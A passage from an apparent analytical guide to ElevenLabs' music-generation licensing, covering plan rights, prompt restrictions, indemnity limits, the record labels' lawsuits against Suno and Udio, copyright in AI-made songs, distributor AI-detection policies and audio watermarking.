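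ElevenLabs hasn't published a total for the Music Marketplace or for training royalties. The $11 million in the title of Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11m to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* went to people who shared their voices in ElevenLabs' voice library, not for music.

ElevenMusic's payments for listens and remixes can also cover recordings made by humans, because the artists who joined at launch brought their own music. ElevenLabs promised them "a direct path to monetization", but Billboard found no details of how the payments would work.

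If a user generates a jingle with Music v2 and sells a café a marketing licence for it, the user receives the Marketplace payout. A Kobalt songwriter whose works helped train the model gets no separate payment for the jingle, and her share of the royalty pool stays the same. She benefits only if ElevenLabs counts Marketplace sales in the revenue that funds the pool, and it hasn't said whether it does.

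## What "cleared for commercial use" permits

A user's rights to a track generated in ElevenCreative or through the API depend on their plan. ElevenLabs lists these rights in its Music Terms of 9 October 2026, which apply to v2, v2.5 and its other music models.

When ElevenLabs calls a track "cleared for commercial use", it means ElevenLabs itself allows the customer to use the track in business. A songwriter or label could still object. In the Music Terms, the company makes customers responsible for "reviewing Output for clearance" before they publish it.

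### What each plan allows

| Plan | Who may subscribe | Downloads a month | Streaming distribution | Film, TV, radio and larger commercial games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individuals | None | No | No |
| Starter | Individuals | 30 minutes | No | No |
| Creator | Individuals | 250 minutes | Yes | No |
| Pro | Individuals | 500 minutes | Yes | No |
| Scale | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 10 employees | 1,500 minutes | Yes | No |
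| Business | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 50 employees | 4,000 minutes | Yes | No |
| Enterprise Music Lite | Anyone | Negotiated | Yes | No |
| Enterprise Music | Anyone | Negotiated | Yes | Yes |

Apart from the uses in its last two columns, the table in the Music Terms allows all commercial use on every plan, online and offline. That includes online adverts, podcasts and background music in a shop, as well as the sync right. Only free users have to credit the company, using words like "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs" that are at least as prominent as the surrounding text.

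ElevenLabs doesn't define film, TV or radio. A commercial that runs on television almost certainly counts as TV. A drama series made for a streaming service probably does too, but a short film on YouTube could count as either film or ordinary online content. Customers in doubt should ask for a written answer, because the contract makes staying within the plan's limits a "material obligation".

The size limits can make a single track expensive. A three-person company can't subscribe to Pro, so it has to buy Scale at $299 a month, even for one jingle. If it signs up for an individual plan anyway, ElevenLabs can suspend the account or remove its tracks.

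The Music Terms also limit how much music a customer can generate each month, and on most paid plans this limit is lower than the download limit. Creator subscribers, for example, can download 250 minutes but generate only 62. But the pricing page lists 147 minutes of API music for the same plan. The 62-minute limit probably applies to ElevenCreative, because the free plan's 11-minute limit matches the ElevenCreative allowance rather than the three minutes listed for the API.

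Customers without an enterprise contract also can't build a music library, which ElevenLabs defines as any collection of tracks that other people may use in their own content, even for free. A video maker who gives followers a pack of 20 backing tracks would break this rule. Sales through ElevenLabs' own Music Marketplace fall under separate terms.

Customers also can't resell access to the models, and under ElevenLabs' API terms only authorised resellers can make music API access available to others. A games studio can still use the API to make music for its own game. An app that turns users' prompts into songs is riskier, because it arguably makes the model available to those users. In November 2025, ElevenLabs counted a company as a reseller only if it added little of its own to the service, but the current definition of model resale has no such condition.

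ElevenLabs promotes the API as a way to build music generation into other products, but developers should still get written permission before launching one. If an app's main purpose is generating music, its developers also have to display the ElevenLabs name prominently alongside their own.

### Upgrading and cancelling

If a customer upgrades, the new plan's rights cover every track already in the account. If the customer later downgrades or cancels, each track falls under the plan "in effect when that Output was created", according to ElevenLabs.

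This creates a problem for people who upgrade for just one month. Suppose someone makes a song on Starter, upgrades to Creator, releases the song on Spotify, then returns to Starter. The release is allowed while the Creator plan lasts. Afterwards, on a literal reading of the licence, the song is a Starter track again and has no streaming rights.

This problem did not arise under the November 2025 terms, because ElevenLabs treated tracks made before an upgrade as if the customer had made them on the higher plan. ElevenLabs may not have meant to change the result when it dropped that wording, but it is safest to upgrade before generating the song.

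### How the rules changed

ElevenLabs tightened its rules after Music v1 came out, then loosened them. The table gives the lowest plan that allowed each use under three versions of the terms. The first column comes from the original v1 terms, which ElevenLabs (2025) last updated on 14 August.

| Use | August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A musician's own promotional post | Starter | Starter | Free |
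| Unsponsored podcast | Starter | Pro | Free |
| Online advert | Starter | Scale | Free |
| Streaming distribution | Starter, but not Enterprise | Creator | Creator |
| Broadcast TV | Enterprise | Enterprise, by negotiation | Enterprise Music |

In August 2025, ElevenLabs' licence terms mainly separated online use from offline use. Starter subscribers could use the music in online adverts, but subscribers below Enterprise could not use it in offline adverts, broadcasts and films, or at large public events. The most expensive plan was the only paid one that didn't allow streaming distribution.

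The November 2025 terms were much stricter for small customers. Starter and Creator customers could use the music mostly for ordinary social media posts and self-promotion. Pro added unsponsored podcasts and videos, and independent games. Only Scale and Business customers could use the music in online adverts, put it on company websites or pay influencers to use it. Even they couldn't use a track as a podcast's theme music, sell it on CD or vinyl, or use it in work for corporate clients. Every plan up to Business also required attribution.

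By October 2026, most of these restrictions had gone. A Pro subscriber can now make an advert, and the ban on client work no longer appears. All three versions exclude film and TV for customers without an enterprise contract. The current exclusion may be broader than the August 2025 one, which covered only offline programmes and films, because ElevenLabs no longer makes that distinction.

ElevenLabs could change the rules again, but it has to give customers 30 days' notice before a change that materially reduces their rights, unless the law or a legal or security risk requires faster action. A business that plans to use a track for years should keep a dated copy of the terms with the file.

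### Rights on launch day

It is unclear which terms applied to Music v2 when it came out on 26 May 2026. The latest known music terms from before the launch, dated November 2025, cover only v1 and its updates, such as v1.5. No v2 terms from launch day seem to be publicly available.

ElevenLabs may have relied on the old terms for a while. The November version of its *Music Model-Specific Terms* (2025) was still on its Korean website on 31 May, five days after the launch. This is weak evidence, because companies often update translated pages late.

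ElevenLabs' general terms of service are better evidence. Both the July 2024 European version and the October 2026 version for most other countries let paying customers use its services commercially and limit free users to non-commercial use, so the same rule probably applied in May 2026. This fits The Decoder's launch report that commercial clearance began with the Starter plan.

The safest assumption for a launch-day customer was therefore that a paid plan allowed some commercial use, within the limits of the v1 table. Under those limits:

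- A Starter subscriber could promote a song on social media but not put it in an advert.
- A Creator subscriber could also release it on Spotify.
- A company with 20 employees could run an online advert on the Business plan.
- A company with 60 employees had to negotiate an enterprise contract.
- No customer without an enterprise contract could use a track on television.

The launch post mentioned none of these limits. If the v1 table applied, an individual on the $99 Pro plan couldn't have used v2 for an advert.

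The October table probably covers customers who made tracks in May and want to use them now, because it governs how customers may use music as well as how they may generate it. Upgrading would make this clearer, since the new plan's rights apply to everything in the account.

### Separate rights in ElevenMusic

The table above doesn't apply to songs made in the ElevenMusic app, which has its own terms of use. When ElevenLabs released v2.5 on 11 September 2026, Mulliner announced that users on every plan, including Free, have rights to what they make. These rights begin when the user creates the track and continue after a downgrade or cancellation.

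The announcement also says that rights and commercial use vary by subscription tier, and refers users to the terms. The promise that "your tracks are yours" therefore doesn't establish that a free user can put a track in an advert.

Free ElevenMusic users can download five lossless tracks a day and Pro subscribers 400 a month, as many as they can generate. The Pro limit used to be ten WAV downloads a month. Free ElevenCreative users can't download any tracks.

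White notes that the app also lets users save a finished track straight to SoundCloud. Free and Starter customers in ElevenCreative don't have streaming rights, so a musician with accounts in both products should keep track of which one each song came from. ElevenCreative is still the better choice for an advert or a client's video, because its terms state which commercial uses the plan allows.

### Five uses under the current terms

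The Music Terms allow a free ElevenCreative user to use generated background music, with a credit, in a YouTube video that earns advertising money. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) limits free users to non-commercial use, but it also gives service-specific terms priority in a conflict, so the Music Terms should prevail. The company's marketing conflicts with this reading. In November, White described the commercial licence as something "that comes with paid plans".

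The free plan also doesn't allow downloads, so the user has no permitted way to move the file into a video editor. The $6 Starter plan solves both problems and removes the need for a credit.

A Creator subscriber can release a song on Spotify and keeps that right after cancelling if they made the song on that plan. A musician who wants a high-quality master needs Pro or above, because ElevenLabs reserves lossless WAV and 192 kbps MP3 downloads for those plans. The subscriber must also follow Spotify's and the distributor's rules on AI music.

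The Business plan allows online adverts but is open only to organisations with fewer than 50 employees, so a 60-person company needs Enterprise Music Lite, which also allows them. If the company also wants to run the advert on television, it needs the full Enterprise Music plan.

An employee's personal Pro subscription wouldn't solve this, because Pro is for individual use only. Hiring a freelancer who has a Pro plan might work, since ElevenLabs has dropped its ban on client work, but it doesn't explain whether "individual use" includes making music for a large company. The company should ask ElevenLabs before paying for the campaign.

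An independent game can use the music on any plan if the game has earned less than $500,000 since its first release, including downloadable extras, and the company that develops or publishes it earned less than $1 million from all its games in its last financial year. Both limits apply to earnings after store fees and refunds. With a 30% store fee and no refunds, a game reaches the first limit at about $714,000 in sales.

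Once the game passes $500,000, the developer has 60 days to move to Enterprise Music, the only plan that covers larger commercial games. A developer who doesn't must remove the music from new copies, but copies distributed before the deadline can keep it. This exception is less useful for a game that runs on a server, because players may not have their own copy of the music.

A game that has earned only $20,000 also loses its independent status if the studio's other games bring the studio's yearly revenue to $1 million. A free game with no adverts or purchases avoids the restriction, because ElevenLabs applies it only to games that make money.

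The last example, a television documentary, needs the full Enterprise Music plan. Business and Enterprise Music Lite are not enough. Releasing it online instead might not help, because it would still be a film. A producer on a smaller plan could probably use a track in an online advert for the documentary, but not in the documentary itself.

### Prompts that ElevenLabs rejects

ElevenLabs prohibits customers from including any of the following in a prompt:

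- the real or stage name of any artist or songwriter, living or dead
- the title of any song or album
- the name of any record label or music publisher
- enough of a song's lyrics to make it clear which song the user means

Read literally, these rules go far beyond copyright. A prompt for music "in the style of Beethoven" would break them, even though anyone can use his music. So would an ordinary word such as "hello" that is also a song title, because only the rule on lyrics depends on what the user seems to mean. The rules also have no exception for a singer who enters her own stage name. ElevenLabs is unlikely to pursue such cases, but a customer can avoid the issue by describing the music rather than naming artists or songs.

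Software enforces some of these rules. According to ElevenLabs' developer documentation, a request for a song that sounds like "Bohemian Rhapsody" returns a `bad_prompt` error with a suggested replacement prompt instead of music. A suitable replacement might describe a theatrical rock song with piano, stacked vocal harmonies and an operatic middle section. The developer can show the suggestion to the user or send it back as a new request.

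Composition plans have a similar check. ElevenLabs says the API returns a `bad_composition_plan` error and an alternative if the styles contain copyrighted content. The copyright check on uploaded recordings also covers Audio Reference, which ElevenLabs intends for music users have made themselves, such as a melody hummed into a phone.

A prompt can pass these checks and still break the contract. ElevenLabs says the prompt filter catches copyrighted lyrics and the names of musicians and bands, but doesn't say whether it also catches the names of record labels or publishers. The filter might also accept a prompt that describes a famous singer's voice in detail without naming the singer, but the Music Terms prohibit imitating an artist in a way that could mislead listeners.

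These checks also can't show that the finished song is original. A prompt for a "slow country waltz" contains nothing to block, yet the model could produce a melody that closely resembles an existing one. ElevenLabs doesn't describe any check on the generated melody and leaves the review to the customer.

### What customers have to check

The Music Terms don't explain how to review a track. Music recognition software can find a matching recording, but it may miss an old melody repeated in a newly generated song. For an expensive campaign, it is worth having a musician who knows the genre listen as well. Customers should also keep the prompt or composition plan, which can help show that they didn't ask for a particular song.

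Customers also guarantee that their uploads and their use of the generated music won't violate anyone's rights. They can find out who owns a recording they upload, so that part is reasonable. The promise about generated music is much harder to keep, because customers can't inspect the training data and may have no way of knowing that a melody came from somebody else's song.

ElevenLabs's general terms give it a permanent, worldwide licence to use what customers upload and generate, including to develop new products. Customers may not be able to grant that licence if somebody else controls some of the rights, such as a label that owns a band's recordings. Customers can turn off training on their content in their account settings, but this doesn't undo any earlier use.

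ElevenLabs also does not promise that generated music will be exclusive. It warns that two customers may receive the same or similar output, and it gives neither any right over the other's. A brand could pay for a jingle and later hear a similar one in a competitor's advert.

### Who pays if a rights holder sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses and legal costs. Many business customers will want one from ElevenLabs in case a publisher claims that a generated song copied an existing one. The Music Terms don't include one on any plan, and the indemnity in the general terms protects ElevenLabs instead.

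If a publisher sues both a Creator subscriber and ElevenLabs over a song's melody, the subscriber has to pay for her own defence. ElevenLabs can also require her to cover its losses and lawyers' fees, while it controls its own defence and any settlement. This indemnity clause applies to claims related to a customer's content or use of the service, with no exception for problems the model itself caused. It also protects ElevenLabs' partners and licensors.

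ElevenLabs also provides its services "as is", without any warranty that they don't infringe other people's rights. If the customer brings a claim against ElevenLabs, the most she can recover is $100 or what she paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A year's payments at the current monthly prices give these limits:

| Plan | Most that ElevenLabs would owe |
|---|---|
| Free | $100 |
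| Starter | $100 |
| Creator | $264 |
| Pro | $1,188 |
| Scale | $3,588 |
| Business | $11,880 |

If a Business customer had to withdraw a $200,000 advertising campaign, the liability limit would cover less than 6% of the cost. ElevenLabs also excludes lost profits and indirect losses, so the customer might not recover even that much. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, so courts may refuse to enforce some of them.

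Consumers in Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, have better protection, at least under the 23 July 2024 version of ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024). Under those terms, only businesses and other organisations have to indemnify ElevenLabs, and the $100 or 12-month limit applies only to them. ElevenLabs accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses that consumers suffer if it breaks the contract. The terms don't protect a consumer from a publisher's claim, and a newer version may have changed them.

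Enterprise customers may be able to negotiate an indemnity, because the Music Terms supplement any written agreement they sign. ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published an indemnity for music, so customers can't assume they have one. A company that needs this protection should ask whether it covers the generated songs as well as the training data, how much ElevenLabs would pay, and whether editing a track or adding its own lyrics would end the protection.

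## Lawsuits, ownership and access to streaming services

Training a music model involves copying recordings. A developer who does this without the owners' permission relies on a legal exception. If a court rules that the exception doesn't apply, the developer may owe damages for every song and have to withdraw the model, and customers may lose a tool they have built into their own products. Developers can avoid this risk by licensing the recordings they train on.

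A model trained under licence can still produce a melody that copies an existing song, and nobody may own the songs it generates, even if they are original.

### The record companies' cases against Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for copying their recordings to train music models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno a month later. Warner has also settled with Udio, so Sony is the only major label still suing it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). Universal and Sony are still suing Suno.

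| Case | Recordings | Highest possible damages | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony against Suno, June 2024 | 560 | $84 million | Motions that could decide the case are due by 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, September 2026 | 60,202 | $9.03 billion | Suno has asked for a pause |
| Sony against Udio, June 2024 | 333 | $50 million | Udio must hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December |
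| Sony against Udio, July 2026 | 30,117 | $4.5 billion | Undecided |

The damages column multiplies the number of recordings by $150,000, the most that US law allows per work. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce damages to $200 per work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026). If Suno loses the second suit, it could therefore owe between about $12 million and $9 billion. The higher figure is well above its June valuation.

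The labels named only a few hundred recordings at first because neither company would disclose its training data. They found tens of thousands more once they gained access to the data. The judges in both cases refused to let the labels add these recordings to the original suits, so the labels filed new suits. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) notes that the judge in the Suno case had suggested filing a new suit.

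Suno has asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until it rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) still forecast a pivotal ruling that summer. Under the new timetable, a decision is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

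More rights holders have sued Suno. In August, the publisher Round Hill Music filed a claim that it says could exceed $1 billion. Singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians say Suno exploits their names, voices and identities, a claim that doesn't depend on copyright. In November, the owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's songs also sued, as Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.

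The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal in June over the money from their AI settlements.

### The fair-use argument and the labels' reply

Fair use is a US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

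Suno says its copying happens in a technical process the public never sees, "in the service of creating an ultimately non-infringing new product". On this argument, the model takes statistical patterns from the recordings, and listeners never receive a copy of any of them. Udio, which shares a law firm with Suno, makes the same argument in the same words. According to Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony’s Bid*, Suno also relies on US rulings about Anthropic and Meta, in which judges found that training a generative model could be transformative, meaning it gives the copied works a new purpose.

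In its *Complaint* (2026) against Udio, Sony Music argues that all four fair use factors favour the labels. It says that the use is commercial, that the generated songs serve the same purpose as the originals, and that the recordings are creative works, which copyright protects most strongly. Sony also alleges that Udio copied the recordings' key expressive features and that its songs compete with them, and calls such a product "the antithesis of fair use".

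Sony also argues that Udio's newer licences prove that a market exists for licensing music for training, so unlicensed copying costs labels income. Universal and Sony make the same argument about Suno's licences. The argument is partly circular, because a label loses a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases declined to count lost training fees as market harm.

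The labels have a stronger argument in market dilution, the theory that large numbers of generated songs can reduce the value of human recordings even if no single song copies another. Universal and Sony cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. But uploads are a poor measure of lost income. In April, Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, put AI music at less than 0.5% of streams across the industry. If he is right, the damage to streaming income was small at that point. His figure doesn't cover adverts and background music, where a generator can replace a track that a company would otherwise have licensed.

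How the companies obtained the music may matter as much as what they did with it. Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP. The labels say this bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical protection against downloading. US law prohibits breaking a control on access to a work, but doesn't prohibit breaking a control on copying it in the same way. Suno and Udio say the cipher only controls copying. In April, the judge in the Udio case let Sony's claim proceed without deciding who was right, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026).

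The labels want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. This is much less than $150,000 per recording, but Suno might have to pay it even if the training was fair use. The claim could also weaken the fair-use defence. In the Anthropic case, the judge accepted the training itself as fair use, but not the building of a permanent library of pirated books. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) interprets that ruling too broadly, as meaning that fair use fails if the training material came from illegal sources.

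### Rulings in Germany

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno and for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany. It ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and pay damages, but the court hasn't yet set the amount. The judgment isn't final, and Suno said it might appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026).

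GEMA's case concerned compositions, and GEMA pointed to generated songs that closely resembled hits such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The same court had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as copying.

US courts may rule differently from the German ones, because Germany has no general fair-use rule. EU law instead has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Rights holders can opt out of it, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026) explains. A developer could therefore win its case in Boston and still need licences to operate in Germany.

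Two more collecting societies have sued Suno, Koda in Denmark in November 2025 and SOCAN in Canada in September 2026. SOCAN is suing over the generated songs and their streaming to Canadian users, not the training, so a training licence alone wouldn't protect a company against a claim like this.

### How much of ElevenLabs' licensing advantage remains

When Music v2 came out in May 2026, ElevenLabs and Suno differed clearly in licensing. Suno had settled with Warner but was still selling models from before the settlement, and Believe was blocking songs made with them.

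Suno then signed deals with BMG in August and Believe in September. The BMG deal also settled Suno's past use of BMG's music. When v6 launched on 9 September, Suno said it had trained the model on licensed Warner music and user data, without data from Universal or Sony. It was still adding music from BMG and participating Believe artists. Suno shares part of its revenue with these partners, who decide how to distribute it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

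Universal and Sony say Suno's v6 still infringes their rights. In their September complaint, they allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an older model's behaviour. They call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", as Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*.

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch". That would mean v6 did not start from an older model's parameters, but it could still have been trained on songs an older model made. Suno's explanations of "user data" do not settle whether it was. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the phrase means signals about which of two generated versions a user preferred, not audio that users uploaded. But Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026)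 reports that Suno listed users' creations among the sources. Many of those creations would be songs from older Suno models, and Suno's terms allow it to train on them. The training records should show what Suno used.

Even if Suno used old songs, the labels would need to show that this was unlawful. If the original training was fair use, the complaint about v6 would be much weaker. If it wasn't, the court would have to decide whether a model that learned from generated songs infringes copyright in the recordings used for the original training.

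Universal's behaviour suggests that ElevenLabs' cleaner history still has some value. Complete Music Update suggested that Universal licensed Udio because Udio agreed to replace its general song generator with a "walled garden", where users can remix songs but not download them, while Suno wanted to offer both. A day later, Universal signed with ElevenLabs, which also kept its general generator and its downloads. So a general generator can't be the only obstacle to a deal with Universal, and Suno's past training is probably another.

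ElevenLabs can no longer present itself as the licensed alternative to an unlicensed Suno. Suno has announced a general model trained on a major label's catalogue, and ElevenLabs has not. ElevenLabs' remaining advantage is that no major record company appears to have sued it over its music models, while Suno faces claims that could exceed its own value. This difference matters most to a business that plans to rely on one supplier for years.

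Udio has licences from Universal, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe, arguably a better list than either competitor's. But users can't export songs from Udio's platform, so advertisers can't use them.

### When a generated song copies another

In their first case, Universal and Sony don't appear to claim that Suno's songs infringe their recordings. Under US law, a new recording that closely imitates an existing one doesn't infringe the copyright in that recording, so a label may have no copyright claim against a generated soundalike.

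The owner of the composition could still object. Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* describes a test from the labels' complaint, in which the labels gave Suno the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll. Suno's output closely matched the original's rhythm and melodic shape. This is good evidence that the model had learned the song, but weak evidence of how often ordinary use produces close copies, since few people enter famous lyrics by accident. ElevenLabs prohibits prompts like this.

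The newer suits put more weight on what the models produce. The Presley and Eminem complaints both include examples of allegedly infringing songs, according to *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

If a customer is sued over a v2 song, the plaintiff is therefore most likely to be a publisher or songwriter. A human songwriter accused of copying can defend herself by showing that she had never heard the older song. That defence may not help someone who used a generator, because a court could consider whether the model had learned from the song. ElevenLabs' licences don't remove this risk, because permission to train on a composition doesn't necessarily include permission to release a new song with the same melody.

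### Who owns the song

ElevenLabs says customers keep any rights in their output "as between" themselves and the company. ElevenLabs therefore won't claim the song, but a contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. Brody says Suno's paying subscribers own what they generate, but Suno says in its terms that it doesn't promise that any copyright exists in the output.

In the United States, copyright protects human authorship and not machine output, but it is hard to decide how much human input is enough. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make the user an author, because they don't give enough control over the result. It also said that human work keeps its protection if it remains recognisable in the output, and that a person can protect a creative selection or arrangement of generated parts.

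Suppose one user types "slow country waltz, woman's voice, brushed drums" and publishes the first result. Another writes her own lyrics, plans the sections, regenerates the bridge eight times and chooses which takes to keep.

| Part of the song | One prompt | Own lyrics and repeated edits |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Not protected, because the model wrote them | Protected |
| Melody and chords | Not protected | Not protected, unless she supplied them |
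| Choice and order of sections | Not protected | Possibly protected as an arrangement |
| Recorded sound | Not protected | Only the parts she performed herself |

What the edits contribute matters more than how many there are. Regenerating a bridge eight times with the same instructions leaves the result mostly to chance, even if the user picks the best version. In 2023, the Copyright Office refused to register an image whose creator had used at least 624 prompts, because he wouldn't exclude the generated material from his claim. In January 2025, it registered an image made by regenerating one area after another, as a selection and arrangement of generated material. Inpainting a song is similar, so the second user has a reasonable case for her arrangement. That protection would be narrow. A competitor couldn't use her lyrics but could probably copy the generated guitar solo.

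She can strengthen her position by contributing more music. If she hums a melody, uploads it as a reference and can still recognise it in the finished song, that melody is her own work. Singing the final vocal herself would also give her rights in that performance. When registering the song in the US, she would have to identify the generated parts and leave them out of her claim.

British law is more favourable to the first user. If a computer generates a musical work without a human author, the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. That person could be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model, but the ElevenLabs contract favours the user. Such a song may also not be original enough to qualify, because British courts usually look for a human author's creative choices. The government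 has consulted on abolishing the rule on computer-generated works.

If a brand generates its jingle from one prompt, an American competitor could probably use the same jingle, because the brand would have no copyright to enforce. A trade mark might help if customers already associate the tune with the brand. Contracts that require freelancers to transfer full copyright are also risky for them, because they may have none to transfer.

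### From the finished file to a streaming service

A musician usually needs a distributor to put a song on Spotify or Apple Music. On 30 April 2026, Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore announced that they were automatically blocking songs made partly or wholly with unlicensed generators. Ladegaillerie told Music Business Worldwide that Believe's software could identify the model and platform used to make a track. Believe had just licensed ElevenLabs, so a Music v2 song shouldn't be blocked.

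Believe didn't accept Suno's songs until the September agreement. It now accepts "all tracks created by artists using Suno's new industry partner model", but not those from the older models (Believe, 2026). The announcement doesn't cover mixed cases, such as a song made with v5.5 in March and edited with v6 in October.

Ladegaillerie also warned other distributors that they were creating "a litigation time bomb" by accepting songs from unlicensed generators. His warning depends on the assumption that unlawful training makes every resulting song illegal. The labels aren't making that argument in their first case against Suno, and no US court appears to have accepted it. A distributor can still reject such songs for business reasons.

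Believe's policy covers only part of the market. Music Business Worldwide cites a review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, which found that Suno had produced more than 90% of the most popular ones and that DistroKid, a competing distributor, had handled over 75%.

The streaming services have their own policies:

- Deezer began labelling albums with AI-generated tracks in June 2025 and keeps fully generated tracks out of its recommendations.
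- Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would display AI credits supplied by artists' labels and distributors, which can separately identify AI vocals, instruments and post-production.
- Apple Music introduced tags in March 2026 that labels and distributors use to declare AI in a recording, composition, artwork or video.

These policies change often, and ElevenLabs makes its customers responsible for following them, including any rules on labels and metadata. The second user's song would probably need separate answers for its human-written lyrics and its generated vocals. It is safest to check the policies when filling in the distributor's upload form.

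### What "99% reliable" means for human musicians

Ladegaillerie said detection technology had become "99% reliable". He didn't say whether this means it detects 99% of generated songs, correctly identifies 99% of human-made ones, or names the right generator 99% of the time. Believe doesn't appear to have published a test that would settle this.

Suppose the detector catches 99% of AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Deezer received about 75,000 AI tracks a day in April, or 44% of all uploads, so the other 56% came to about 95,500 a day. The detector would wrongly flag about 955 human tracks a day, or almost 350,000 a year.

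The chance that a flagged song is human also depends on how common AI songs are. If $p$ is the share of uploads that are AI, $d$ the share of AI songs the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human songs it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{human}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f+p\,d}$$

For 100,000 uploads, with $d=0.99$ and $f=0.01$:

| AI share of uploads | AI songs flagged | Human songs flagged | Share of flagged songs that are human |
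|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 43,560 | 560 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |

If AI tracks made up the same share of uploads as at Deezer in April, nearly all of the detector's flags would be correct. At a distributor whose customers rarely use AI, half of its flags would be wrong. Believe hasn't published the AI share of its own uploads, so Deezer's figure may not apply to it.

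The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of songs on an album. If each song has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a 12-song album made entirely by humans has a $1-0.99^{12}$ chance of at least one false flag, or about 11%. The errors probably aren't independent, because an artist whose production style resembles generated music could have several songs flagged while most artists have none. For that artist, a quick appeal to a human reviewer matters more than the average error rate.

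Believe's policy also requires its software to distinguish licensed generators from unlicensed ones, as well as AI music from human music. Since September, it has also had to distinguish Suno v6 from Suno v5.5. Models from the same company may leave similar traces in the sound, especially if the newer one was trained on the older one's songs. Short edits are also hard to detect, since a three-second repair in a human recording gives the software little to analyse.

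### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark could make identification easier. It is a faint pattern that the generator adds to the sound, too quiet for listeners to notice but detectable by a program that knows what to look for. A simple version adds a secret sequence $w_i$ of +1s and −1s, with strength $\alpha$, to the audio samples $x_i$:

$$y_i=x_i+\alpha w_i$$

To find the mark, the program multiplies the finished audio by the same sequence and takes the average:

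$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i w_i=\alpha+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i w_i$$

The music is unrelated to the secret sequence, so its contributions mostly cancel out. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of a sample, the last term is usually around $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Ten seconds of one channel at 44.1 kHz contain 441,000 samples, so a mark one hundredth as strong as the music would be about 6.6 times as large as the remaining noise. This makes a false alarm very unlikely.

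This simple version stops working if somebody trims or slows the file, because the sequence no longer lines up with the audio. Better systems can survive some of these changes, but a determined user may still remove the mark. A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular generator made the sound, but a missing one proves very little, because the song might also come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, including one that somebody runs on their own computer.

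Provenance data is a record attached to a file naming the tool that made the file, often with a digital signature that reveals tampering. It can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. Converting a WAV file to MP3 or recording the song again can remove the record.

Suno has committed to watermarking and to audio fingerprinting, which identifies a song by comparing its sound with a database and adds nothing to the file. Under its October 2026 terms, ElevenLabs may mark output as AI-generated but doesn't guarantee that any track carries a watermark or provenance signal.

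A customer therefore can't count on a watermark to show a distributor that a song came from ElevenLabs and not from an unlicensed generator. Keeping the song's ID, its composition plan and the original download would help with an appeal. ElevenLabs also states that its marking doesn't satisfy a customer's own duty to disclose AI use, so if a distributor requires an AI label, the customer has to add one even to a watermarked file.
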